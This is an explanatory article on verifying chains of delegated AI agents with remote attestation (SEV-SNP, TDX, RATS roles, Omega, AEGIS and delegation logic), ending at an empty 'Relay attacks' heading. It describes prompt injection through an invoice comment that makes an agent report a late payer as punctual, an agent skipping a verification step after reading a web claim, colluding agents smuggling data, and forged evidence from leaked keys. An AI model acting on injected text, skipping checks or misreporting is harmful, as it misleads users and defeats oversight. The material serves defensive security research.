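# Multi-hop attestation: verifying chains of delegated AI agents

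## What remote attestation is and why a chain of agents is harder

Remote attestation lets one computer prove to another, over a network, what software it is running and on what kind of hardware. It is usually used in the cloud, where a customer's program runs on a machine that another company owns. That company's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges, can ordinarily read and alter anything in the machine's memory. Background checks and access logs make abuse less likely but do not remove that access.

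Attestation depends on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the processor isolates in hardware. If the design holds, the machine's operator cannot read or change the code and data inside. A TEE can enclose a single process, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

An AI *agent* is a program driven by a language model that plans, uses tools and may delegate tasks to other agents. It often holds its user's documents and passwords, so the user has good reason to ask what code is handling them. Each handover of a task from one party to another is a *hop*, and after two or three hops the user's data may be on machines whose owners the user has never heard of. The user would like proof about all of these machines, but engineers have mostly built attestation to give one party proof about one other.

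### One attestation, step by step

An agent might run in a virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains attestation on such a server from the silicon upwards.

It starts before the agent does. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, loads the virtual machine's initial memory page by page and keeps a running hash of what it has loaded. (A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short value, and changing one byte of the data changes the value.) For an ordinary page $i$ the running value is

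$$d_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(d_{i-1},\ \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{page}_i),\ \mathrm{address}_i,\ \mathrm{type}_i,\ \mathrm{permissions}_i\big)$$

Because each value includes the previous one, the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different final value. This final value is the *measurement*. In a typical launch, it covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's startup options and the starting state of the CPU, but not anything the machine loads after boot.

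Once the virtual machine is running, it can request a report from the Secure Processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the firmware versions, some settings and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies itself. If those 64 bytes hold the hash of the public key that the agent uses for its encrypted connections, whoever checks the report can conclude that the connection ends inside the measured machine, and not at an impostor passing along somebody else's report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same point about TEEs in general, that attestation establishes the properties of an environment and that tying those properties to the endpoint that receives the data is a further step. The 64 bytes can also carry a number that the checker has just chosen, which shows that the report is new. The Secure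 Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip at the factory, and the signed report is called *evidence*.

A *verifier* then appraises the evidence. It follows a chain of certificates from AMD's root key, through an intermediate key, to the certificate for this chip at this firmware version, and checks the report's signature against that certificate. That certificate is an *endorsement*, a manufacturer's statement that the hardware can produce sound evidence. A valid signature proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, and a virtual machine running malware would get an equally valid one. So the verifier also checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, that the 64 bytes are the expected ones, and that the measurement equals a *reference value*, the known hash of the correct software.

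The agent's *deployer*, the organisation that runs it and controls its signing key, can supply that reference value by computing the hash in advance. Asad and colleagues point out that this works only if every component builds to exactly the same bytes each time. A different timestamp inside one binary is enough to change the hash.

If every check passes, the verifier signs an *attestation result*, and a *relying party* uses it to decide whether to send the data, release a key, or refuse.

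### Who decides what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the names for these parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most Internet protocols, published it as RFC 9334. The document is informational and defines the roles and what passes between them, but no message format or protocol. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the endorser is usually the manufacturer, and the reference value provider supplies the known-good hashes. Each role is a job rather than a particular machine, so one company can fill several roles, and a relying party can act as its own verifier.

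Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about it. Evidence helps establish whether a system is trustworthy, but the relying party must still decide whether to trust it. Their architecture therefore has two sets of rules, or *appraisal policies*. The verifier applies one to the evidence, and the relying party applies the other to the verifier's result. In their example, a company checks laptops before letting them onto its network. Every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer may pass the verifier's appraisal, but the company may still want to admit only the laptops it owns.

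The relying party also needs a reason to trust the verifier. Ordinarily it stores the verifier's public key in advance and accepts any result signed with that key. A more cautious relying party can make the verifier attest first, appraise that evidence, and only then accept the verifier's results about other machines. This is already a chain of two steps, and it works because the relying party does the first check itself.

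RFC 9334 describes two routes for the messages. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and presents it to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport at borders. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result, as an employer might check a degree with an applicant's university. A passport can serve several relying parties, which need to understand only the format of the result. A background check lets the relying party deal directly with the verifier, but possibly sensitive details of the attester's machine pass through the relying party. Intel's commercial verifier, Intel Trust Authority, supports both models. Intel's *Attestation overview* describes evidence reaching the service either directly from the attester or through the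 relying party. In both cases, Intel notes, the relying party must be able to check the token that the service issues.

In both models, a relying party decides whether to trust an attester that it deals with directly. Neither model defines how a party two hops away should interpret the result.

### A user, two agents and a database

Suppose a user wants to know which of her firm's customers paid late last quarter. She asks agent A, an orchestrator that plans and delegates the work. A passes the question to agent B, which specialises in analysis. B queries C, a tool server in front of the invoice database, works out the answer and returns it to A, which replies to the user. Three different companies run A, B and C, each on different hardware.

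| Link | Task | Hardware | What the hardware isolates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orchestration | AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | One report, one measurement |
| B | Analysis | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU | A whole virtual machine, the GPU's memory and the connection between them | A TDX report with five measurement registers, and a separate GPU report |
| C | Database access | Intel SGX | One process | One report, one measurement |

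The reports differ more than they appear to in the table. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software and get the same hashes, notes that software can update four of TDX's five registers while the machine runs, whereas SGX and SEV-SNP report a single measurement. B needs two reports because its language model runs largely on the GPU, which TDX alone does not cover. In the arrangement that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, a relying party checks the TDX and NVIDIA reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. In tests for *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a TDX machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU took only 1.16 seconds on average, from when the attester started the process until it received the result. A user who wanted to appraise the whole chain herself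 would therefore need four reports, certificates from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, and reference values for software from three companies, two of which she has no dealings with.

Usually she attests only A. She then has good grounds to believe that a genuine AMD processor with a known firmware version launched the program she expected, and that her encrypted connection ends inside that program. She has learned nothing directly about B and C, because A's Secure Processor measures only A's memory. If she has A's source code and can see that it refuses to send data to an agent that fails attestation, she can infer that B passed attestation before receiving data from A. But that inference depends on a verifier and a list of acceptable measurements for B that A's company picked.

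The protocols that connect the agents do not fill the gap. A would typically reach B over Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025 for communication between agents, and B would reach C over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists attestation among the gaps in both. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, observes that a remote agent hides its internal state by design, so a client cannot verify what the agent does with the data it receives.

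A can still check B outside the protocol. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called CrossGuard in which Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP environments attest to each other, so in principle this works even if A and B run on hardware from different manufacturers. But A's check gives the user no assurance about B until someone gives her the result and she has a reason to rely on it.

### Code, authority and data

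Whether the user can trust the chain involves three questions with different answers. The first is what evidence shows which software runs at A, B and C, and on what hardware. The second is who permitted whom to do what, from the user's request down to B's query. The third is how data flowed from the rows that left C to the sentence that reached the user.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a common format for evidence that passes between companies. It separates authority from execution and provenance (the record of which agents and inputs a result came from) because different parties vouch for them and different checks apply. The delegator or credential issuer vouches for authority, which is checked for scope, time limits and the line of delegation. The agent's runtime, the tool or an outside observer vouches for what happened, and that evidence is checked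 for the order of events and whether each one follows from a decision to allow it.

A chain of agents can exceed the user's authority even when every machine runs approved software. Suppose that A, B and C all pass attestation, but A drops the words "last quarter" when it summarises the job for B. B then queries C with a credential that identifies B's server and opens the entire invoice table, and reads five years of invoices that the user never meant to expose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which an action is authenticated but no longer matches what the user authorised. The remedy in principle is *attenuation*, the rule that each hop may pass on no more authority than it received. Enforcing it takes separate machinery, because a signature proves who sent a request but doesn't limit what the sender can ask for.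 In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a synthetic four-party workflow for healthcare reimbursements, with a signature on the request at every hop and protection against replayed messages. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, but an isolated test of the delegation path showed that it did not enforce attenuation.

*The authority and data are sound, but the evidence about code is broken.* This time A hands B a read-only credential for last quarter's invoices, valid for an hour. Signed records trace every figure in the answer back to a row in C. But B's company has run short of TDX machines and moved B to an ordinary server, where administrators can read the invoices in memory. C sees a valid credential and answers. The permissions and the trail of records look correct, and only a request for B's evidence would expose the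 change.

Data can be misattributed even when every machine runs approved software and no one exceeds their permissions. Suppose A is connected to several tools, and its language model reads all their outputs as one long text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, reports as a weakness of MCP that this text does not mark which server each output came from. A could therefore credit B for an answer that includes two numbers from another tool. The hardware evidence about A would be unchanged, because A ran the program it was supposed to run.

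*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft and so work in progress, sketches one way to tie the chains together. It would bind a signed record of an agent's action, including the authority for the action and its outcome, to evidence from the underlying hardware. When A's company delegates to B's, both companies also need audit records that agree and refer to each other, but according to *AI Identity*, no single standard for such records has yet been widely adopted.

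### The problem as of May 2026

In May 2026, Forough and colleagues listed compound attestation, a proof about a whole chain of agents, first among their open research problems. They write that current frameworks are designed mainly for bilateral attestation, where one verifier attests one enclave. Combining claims along a chain would require attestation to be transitive in some controlled way, which no TEE architecture supports natively. If A has verified B and B has verified C, whether the user may trust C depends on what each claim covers, how the delegation works, and whether an intermediary has *re-attestation authority*, meaning permission to verify the next agent on behalf of parties further up the chain.

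They find that "a complete attestation calculus for multi-hop agent chains" is missing. This would be, in effect, a set of rules for drawing a conclusion about the chain from evidence about its links. It would have to cover execution integrity, provenance, freshness (whether the evidence is recent enough and not a replay), revocation and the scope of each delegation together, and still be efficient enough to run.

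Forough and colleagues' comparison of seven existing systems supports their claim, though "complete" is a demanding standard and a survey can overlook things. By their coding, two systems directly protect the integrity of execution: TEEChat (a private chat service on confidential virtual machines) and Omega (a runtime for agents on AMD and NVIDIA hardware). Two others directly cover provenance: AttestMCP (an extension of MCP) and BlockA2A (which keeps an audit log on a blockchain). No system directly covers both, and none gets more than partial credit for freshness.

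## What attestation of a single agent proves

Forough and colleagues define execution integrity as the assurance that the attested code path and the state of the running program are the ones the relying party intended. For an ordinary web service, a matching measurement comes close to providing this assurance, since the code determines what the service does with each input. An agent's code determines much less of its behavior. Its model chooses the next step after reading the conversation, documents and tool outputs, so this data can change what the agent decides to do.

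### What "ran the intended code" means for an agent

The *configuration* $c$ of an agent consists of the runtime (the program that drives the model and carries out its tool calls), the model weights, any adapters, the system prompt, the tool list and the policy. Its *state* $s$ is what it has accumulated along the way: memory, retrieved documents and the conversation so far. For a request $x$, the agent's answer is

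$$r = F(c, s, x, z)$$

where $z$ stands for the random numbers that the model uses when it picks its words.

An agent *ran the intended code* for the answer $r$ if each part of $c$ equals a reference value that the relying party accepts, no part of $c$ changed between its measurement and the answer, and $r$ is the output of this computation rather than of another program. The definition places no condition on $s$.

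A signature must cover an answer to show where it came from. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) have a measured program compute $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$ and place $d$ in the report that the TEE signs. They tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification failed in all 100 trials where they altered the response and in all 10 where they changed one line of the measured program.

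Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, also tested a swapped model. The test used a software emulator of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that keeps measurements in registers and signs them on request. One register held a digest that stood in for the model. After Sokolov changed the digest, the signature was still valid, but the checker reported that the register no longer matched its reference value. An old signature also failed because it lacked the checker's latest *nonce*, an unpredictable number sent as a challenge. Sokolov emulated the chip and hashed no real model, so the experiment shows that the protocol can work but did not test the security of actual hardware.

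Such a signature ties an answer to a configuration, but it does not let anyone reproduce the answer. Rerunning the same model on the same input would often produce different text, because models usually sample at random from likely words. Sokolov notes that reproducing the answer would also require attesting the sampling settings and the exact state of the random-number generator. Even then the results can differ, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which affects the rounding.

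### What a measurement can cover

The runtime is the easiest part to attest. If the deployer puts the agent's program in the initial file system, the launch measurement on A's AMD machine already covers it.

Model weights can fill many gigabytes, and a machine usually loads them after boot, too late for the launch measurement. Software that the hardware has measured must then hash the weights and add the hash to the evidence. Sokolov calls this an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. A deployer that skips this step can replace an audited model with a cheaper one without changing the evidence. Adapters, such as LoRA weights, are small sets of extra weights that developers train to change how a base model behaves. They need their own hash because the base model's hash stays the same whichever adapter the runtime loads.

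The system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model, is short and easy to hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an architecture for agents that work across company boundaries. Before an agent runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with the approved values, and refuses the request if anything differs. So far this check exists only in a simulation, where the monitor makes the comparisons inside its own process. The monitor does not sign a report or measure the host, so a remote party would have nothing to verify.

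Even with a signed hash, a user cannot tell what the prompt instructs the model to do. She has to read the prompt or rely on someone who has, and Jin and colleagues point out that developers treat prompts as proprietary. Their system keeps the agent private by leaving it out of the measurement. The TEE measures a wrapper program that contains an open-source *guardrail*, a filter on the agent's responses and tool calls, and the wrapper loads the agent afterwards. A user can check that the guardrail processed a response, but learns nothing about the agent. This works only if the wrapper has no flaw that lets the agent bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper should accept only prompts, not executable code, after it has been measured.

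A tool list can contain names, addresses or hashes of code. B could hash the code of a tool on its own machine, but C runs elsewhere, so B's measurement can include at most C's address and description. Only evidence from C can show which code runs at that address. The policy, which defines what the agent may read, call or send, is a file that can also be hashed. Its hash is useful only if measured code enforces the rules where the agent cannot interfere.

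Memory, retrieved documents and the conversation have no reference values. A deployer can compute the correct hash of a kernel in advance, but not that of an invoice B has yet to read. Software can hash this material as it arrives, which records what the agent read, but a verifier has nothing to compare the record with. The material also keeps changing after any check, and some of it is outside the TEE. In the single-agent model that Forough and colleagues sketch, local memory, credentials and tool-policy checks are inside the attested boundary, while document stores and outside tools are wholly or partly outside it.

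### How Omega builds an agent's identity

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that measures most of the configuration and a little of the state. Omega runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels, and Omega uses three. A small *trusted monitor* runs at the highest level. An orchestrator, which launches agents and checks their calls, runs one level below. Agents and models run at the lowest level, so a hijacked agent cannot alter the software that measures it.

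The identity builds up in layers. At launch, the AMD Secure Processor measures the monitor. The monitor runs a virtual TPM, which records measurements of the firmware, kernel and orchestrator as they load. The boot continues only if the firmware and kernel match their reference values. Omega then attests the GPU.

On first use, the user sends a nonce. Omega generates a key pair for the connection and requests an AMD report that includes the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of the GPU's report. Once the user has checked all this, she has an encrypted channel to that particular machine and does not need to repeat the check.

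When a task arrives, Omega fetches the agent's code, model, data and policy from a registry and hashes whatever it has not hashed before. (The data include any LoRA adapters.) After the agent finishes, Omega also hashes the request, the user's own policy and the result. In outline, the user receives

$$R = \big(h_{\text{code}},\ h_{\text{model}},\ h_{\text{data}},\ h_{\text{agent policy}},\ h_{\text{request}},\ h_{\text{user policy}},\ h_{\text{result}},\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

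Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*, because each report needs new hashes only for what is new. In their example application, the system prompt is a string in the agent's code, and a supervisor program in the same application sets the tool list, so $h_{\text{code}}$ would cover both.

A proof in Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, shows that if a report passes verification, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that request. The proof assumes that the CPU and GPU reports are sound and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry.

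Most of the hashing happens only once. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds on average, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the request and result added about 0.2 seconds. Omega's agents took 5 to 20 percent less time per turn than agents that each ran in their own confidential virtual machine, and 36 percent more time than agents in ordinary containers. Both comparisons exclude hashing time.

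However, Bodea and colleagues tested the prototype without the privilege levels or the measured boot, which are a central part of the design. They estimated the overhead of switching levels from a separate benchmark. The timings come from real hardware, but the prototype did not run the full chain from AMD's report up to the agent's code.

### The claims a standard token would carry

A's company and the user need agreed names for the contents of B's evidence to make sense of it. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a set. It is an Internet-Draft, which means it is work in progress, and its February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August. The draft adds 13 claims about AI agents to the Entity Attestation Token, a format for signed claims about a device or program. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised that format in 2025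 as RFC 9711.

| Part of the agent | In Omega's design | In the proposed EAT profile |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Hardware report and virtual TPM | Reference to a list of software components |
| Model weights | Hash | Hash of weights and architecture, and an identifier |
| Adapters | Hash | No separate claim |
| System prompt | Within the hash of the agent's code | No claim, but a possible future addition |
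| Tool list | Within the hash of the application's code | Capabilities and permitted addresses, as text |
| Policy | Hashes of the agent's and the user's policies | Hash of the input policy, and a data-retention rule as text |
| Memory | Encrypted storage with a counter that exposes rollback; no hash in the report | No claim |
| Retrieved documents | Tool calls in a log | No claim |
| Conversation | Hashes of the request and the result | No claim |

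The profile includes claims about which dataset the developer trained on and how much privacy protection they applied during training. Measured software can compute the hash of a model file, but it cannot work out either of these from the weights, so somebody has to vouch for them. Messous advises verifiers to check claims against authoritative registries.

The source of a claim also matters. In the draft's layered design, the TEE reports the model hash so that the agent does not report its own. But the draft only recommends binding claims to hardware, and only "where available", so a token with a valid signature and the right model hash could come from an ordinary server whose operator typed in the hash.

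### Two identical agents and one hostile document

Suppose B's company runs two copies of B on identical machines, with the same runtime, weights, prompt, tools and policy, so their measurements are equal. Each copy reads half of the invoices from C. In one half, a customer has written in a comment field that any AI system reading the invoice should list the customer as having paid on time. The copy that reads the comment obeys it, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*.

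Both copies ran the intended code. They have the same $c$ and differ only in $s$. The evidence about each is correct, but it does not show that the answer is right. A signed hash of a program gives no information about the program's inputs or its state while it runs, a limitation that *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) criticised long before anyone applied attestation to language models.

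Omega would give the user somewhat more information. Its reports on the two copies would contain different hashes for the results, and its log would show which tools each copy called. Neither the reports nor the log would mark the comment as hostile, so someone would still have to read the invoice.

A policy can limit what a misled agent does. Bodea and colleagues placed malicious text in a model's context and tested five kinds of attack. Without a policy, the model made a harmful tool call in 98 percent of cases, and with a policy none got through. For one kind of attack, the policy asked the user to confirm the action, so that result depends on the user refusing. They also used mock tools and wrote a policy to fit each attack. The policies did not undo the effect of the malicious text on the model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts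 under normal conditions, 71.2 percent with malicious text in its context, and 81 percent with both the malicious text and a policy. Rules about tool calls would not stop B from listing a late payer as punctual, because B can do that without making a forbidden call.

An attested guardrail has a similar weakness, because the proof that it ran is just as valid for the unsafe items it missed. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe items. A dishonest developer can also keep testing against an open-source guardrail until something gets through, which is why Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

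### An attested agent and an unattested model

A has no GPU, so suppose it sends each prompt over the internet to a model that a fourth company runs on ordinary servers. Even flawless evidence from A can't establish that A ran the intended code, because the weights are part of $c$ and nothing has measured them. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the intended program sent the prompt to a certain address and handled the reply as intended. A's evidence stays the same if the fourth company switches to a cheaper model or its administrators read the user's prompts.

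In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail model, Llama Guard, also ran behind an outside service. The proof therefore covered the code that consulted the guardrail model, but not the model's weights. The wrapper is open source, so anyone can read which services it calls, and it can check a service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine provider. Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust that provider.

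For a proprietary model behind a cloud service, Messous recommends a claim with the model's identifier, which the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. The user then has the provider's statement about which model it runs, but no measurement of the model. A measurement requires evidence from the model server, which becomes another link to verify even though the user would describe A as a single agent.

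### Evidence about behaviour

The user wants to know whether an agent behaves acceptably, and the identity of its code is only an indirect sign of that. Haldar and colleagues set out to attest behaviour directly, using the Java virtual machine, a program that runs other programs in a form independent of the hardware. The layers below attest the virtual machine by its hash in the usual way. Because the virtual machine can inspect and control every program inside it, it can then report on those programs at a remote party's request, such as whether a program's outgoing messages obey a protocol. The remote party can also send its own code to do the checking.

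One of their reasons was that hashes scale badly. If users can apply any subset of $n$ patches to a program, it can have up to $2^n$ versions, and a verifier needs a reference value for every version it accepts. The problem is likely to be worse for agents, since changing one word of a system prompt changes its hash.

In the prototype, the virtual machine monitored a simplified file-sharing program to check that a machine announced only its own network address and offered only files that existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. The team had no trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates started at the operating system. They had not yet implemented checks on messages that pass through several machines.

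Only part of this applies to agents. A monitor can still watch what an agent does. But Java code contains types and other structure that software can analyse before the program runs, and a file of model weights has no comparable structure from which a verifier could establish that the model will ignore instructions in an invoice.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for agents on scientific computing clusters. It is meant to catch an agent that has valid credentials but has come under an attacker's control through something it read. Each agent gets a profile, based on its job, that sets out which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task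 description.

A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts programs. Once a second, a collector on the same machine signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, or suspends or ends the job. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, because two hijacked agents could pass data this way.

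Li and colleagues tested four attacks: malicious text in a shared data file, malicious text in a temporary folder on a shared machine, a compromised tool, and agents that cooperate to smuggle data out. On a real machine, AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically leaked, which is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but can be a whole password. The verifier used less than 0.055 percent of the processor's time. In a scripted comparison on the same kinds of attack, three conventional defences caught two attacks each and a fourth caught none. Six harmless workflows, with 42 actions in total, set off no false alarms.

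The test was small, and the same team wrote the attacks and the rules. In the scripted tests, removing any one of four specialised checks made AEGIS miss only the attack that check was meant to catch, and rules about file paths alone caught nothing. Only a list of known injection patterns, which AEGIS leaves off by default, caught the compromised tool. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile doesn't cover does not count as a violation. AEGIS could tell the two copies of B apart if the misled one contacted a forbidden address, but not if it only misreported a payment.

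In AEGIS, Li and colleagues also assume that the kernel, collector, scheduler and verifier are trustworthy, and all of these belong to whoever runs the cluster. That is reasonable for a university defending its own machines, but not enough for a user who doubts B's company, which could sign any records it liked. She would first need a TEE to measure the kernel and the collector, and the evidence about behaviour would then rest on a hash of the monitoring software. The same is true of Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine and Omega's policy checks.

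### When an attestation key leaks

All hardware evidence depends on a signing key that the machine's operator cannot read. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that exposed attestation keys on server TEEs. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope for these products. Bodea and colleagues also exclude them from Omega's threat model.

This exclusion is awkward because remote attestation is meant for people who don't trust the machine's operator, and the operator, or the data centre that houses the machine, has physical access to it.

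Anyone who holds an exposed key can forge a link. With the key of one genuine TDX machine, they can run altered software on an ordinary server and sign a report that contains B's correct measurements, the nonce A just sent and the public key of the server's own connection. The CPU report passes every check a verifier normally makes, because the certificate shows only that the key belongs to a real Intel processor, not who is using it. If the GPU's evidence is forged too, or A never asks for it, A will send the task and may honestly tell the user that B passed. Revoking the key's certificate would stop this, but only after somebody discovers the leak. Until then, the user's proof depends on the physical security of every site that houses a link in the chain, and the evidence does not show where those sites are.

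## When one agent's check of another can be relied on by a third party

Suppose a user attests A, A attests B, and B attests C. It doesn't follow from these three facts that the user can trust C with her question. Similarly, an employer who has vetted a recruiter has not vetted the recruiter's candidates. The employer may still have good reason to rely on the recruiter's choices, but that depends on how the recruiter makes them.

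With the missing steps filled in, the argument from A to B looks like this:

1. Evidence shows that A runs a particular program.
2. That program hands over a task only after it has checked the next agent's evidence against a policy.
3. The policy admits only agents that the user would accept.
4. The agent that passed the check is the one that received the task and did the work.
5. The user has agreed to rely on A's judgement of other agents.
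6. Therefore the user may trust B.

The user's own check of A establishes line 1 and can help establish line 2, but the other premises need separate support. The argument from B to C needs every premise again, with B in A's place, and the user knows less about B than about A.

### The check and the policy behind it

Suppose A's system prompt instructs the model to verify every agent before delegating to it, and A's deployer provides a tool for this. The tool works correctly and A's measurement covers it, but the model decides when to call it. The model then reads a claim on a web page that B has already passed attestation, and skips the call. A's evidence is the same as it would be if the model had made the call. The user would be wrong to infer from it that B had passed, because the program she verified can delegate without checking.

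To support line 2, the check has to be in ordinary code between the model and the network, so that nothing the model writes can open a connection to an unchecked agent. The hardware also has to measure that code. Otherwise A's company could swap in a routine that approves every agent, for instance if A downloads its checking routine after boot.

Even if A always checks B, A's policy may accept a build that the user would refuse. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can fetch its appraisal policy from the policy's owner over a protocol, the owner can configure it, or a developer can program it in. Suppose A fetches its list of acceptable measurements from A's company. To track down a fault, the company adds to the list a build of B that writes every query to a debugging log. B passes, and A truthfully tells the user so. She would have refused that build because it writes her customers'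 names and debts to the log.

Programming the list into A would solve this, since A's measurement would then cover the list and anyone with the source code could read it. But a new version of C would change B's list and therefore B's measurement, which would in turn change A's list and A's measurement. The user would then need a new reference value for A because of a patch to a database server two hops away. A's developers could instead let A accept new lists only if someone the user trusts has signed them. The user would then depend on the signer's judgement as well as on A's code.

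### When an attester becomes a verifier

The user at the start of the chain resembles the cautious relying party in RFC 9334, which makes a verifier attest before it accepts any results. If the evidence is satisfactory, the relying party "can choose to accept" that verifier for further attesters.

In the example chain, the user would appraise A's evidence herself and then accept A as a verifier for B. A could repeat the procedure with B and accept B as a verifier for C. Each acceptance is the choice of the party that did the appraising, and RFC 9334 has no rule that makes A's choice to accept B's results binding on the user.

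Line 5 of the argument supplies the missing permission, which Forough and colleagues call re-attestation authority. This permission can be absent even when every check is sound. Suppose the user's firm has agreed to rely on A for judgements about analysis agents, but requires its own verifier to appraise any machine that stores customer records. A checks B properly, B checks C properly under a policy that the firm would have approved, and C is exactly what it should be. The user is still not permitted to rely on B's result about C, because her firm never agreed to rely on B's judgements about databases, and nobody has promised the firm that B will maintain its standards.

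RFC 9334 defines no message that A could use to show B or C that it holds such a permission, but the user can record the permission locally. A relying party records its trust in a verifier as a *trust anchor*, a stored public key with data that limit the kinds of information for which the key is authoritative. The user's anchor for A could limit A to statements about analysis agents, as could her appraisal policy for attestation results.

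### What "speaks for" adds

In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a logic for requests that reach a server through several machines, not all equally trusted. The logic deals with *principals*, which can be people, machines, keys or communication channels, and the statements they make.

In the logic, "$X$ says $s$" means that one can proceed as though $X$ had asserted $s$. It does not follow that $s$ is true. A principal $X$ *speaks for* $Y$, written $X \Rightarrow Y$, if whenever $X$ says something, one can believe that $Y$ says the same thing. A key that only one person holds speaks for that person, for instance. Lampson and colleagues define the relation with a joint principal $X \wedge Y$, which says something only when both $X$ and $Y$ say it:

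$$(X \Rightarrow Y) \equiv (X = X \wedge Y)$$

Unlike "verified", this relation is transitive. If $X = X \wedge Y$ and $Y = Y \wedge Z$, then

$$X = X \wedge (Y \wedge Z) = (X \wedge Y) \wedge Z = X \wedge Z$$

and so $X \Rightarrow Z$. A chain of "speaks for" links therefore holds together at any length, and the difficulty moves to establishing each link.

The logic can be applied to the user's problem. Let $U$ be the user in her role of deciding which agents are acceptable, and let $\mathrm{ok}(B)$ be the statement that B is acceptable. A's evidence contains the hash of a public key $K_A$, so after checking it the user has grounds for $K_A \Rightarrow A$. When A signs a result about B with that key, she can conclude that A says $\mathrm{ok}(B)$. To get from there to "$U$ says $\mathrm{ok}(B)$", she needs $A \Rightarrow U$, and more evidence about A's software will not provide it. It comes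 from what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff axiom, where $\supset$ means "implies":

$$\big(U \text{ says } (A \Rightarrow U)\big) \supset (A \Rightarrow U)$$

In other words, the user can let A speak for her by saying so.

The user should not let A speak for her without limits, since A could then say anything in her name. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version of the "speaks for" relation that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file. Re-attestation authority fits this version because A speaks for the user only in statements of the form $\mathrm{ok}(\ldots)$.

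The restriction matters again at the next hop. Suppose A says $B \Rightarrow U$, meaning that B should also be able to approve agents for the user. If A speaks for the user without restriction, then $U$ says $B \Rightarrow U$, and the handoff axiom makes it true. B could then do the same for C, and C for anyone, without the user's knowledge. If A speaks for her only about which agents are acceptable, then $B \Rightarrow U$ falls outside A's authority, and B's approval of C doesn't count as hers. Permission to check the next agent is therefore separate from permission to appoint another checker. A user who wants a chain of three agents but not thirty has to grant the second permission explicitly and limit the chain's length.

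The logic also has an operator for quoting. If A tells the user that B told A that C passed, the user has "A says (B says $\mathrm{ok}(C)$)". Lampson and colleagues point out that A could be mistaken or lying, so B may never have said it. Attestation helps a little, because a user who can read A's code and see that it copies B's results faithfully has less reason to fear a lie. A result signed by B is better because A can't alter it, but to check the signature the user needs to know which key speaks for B, and she normally learns this from A.

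The logic does not represent time, as Lampson and colleagues acknowledge. "A says $\mathrm{ok}(B)$" has no date, so the logic cannot show whether B has changed since A checked it.

### Relay attacks

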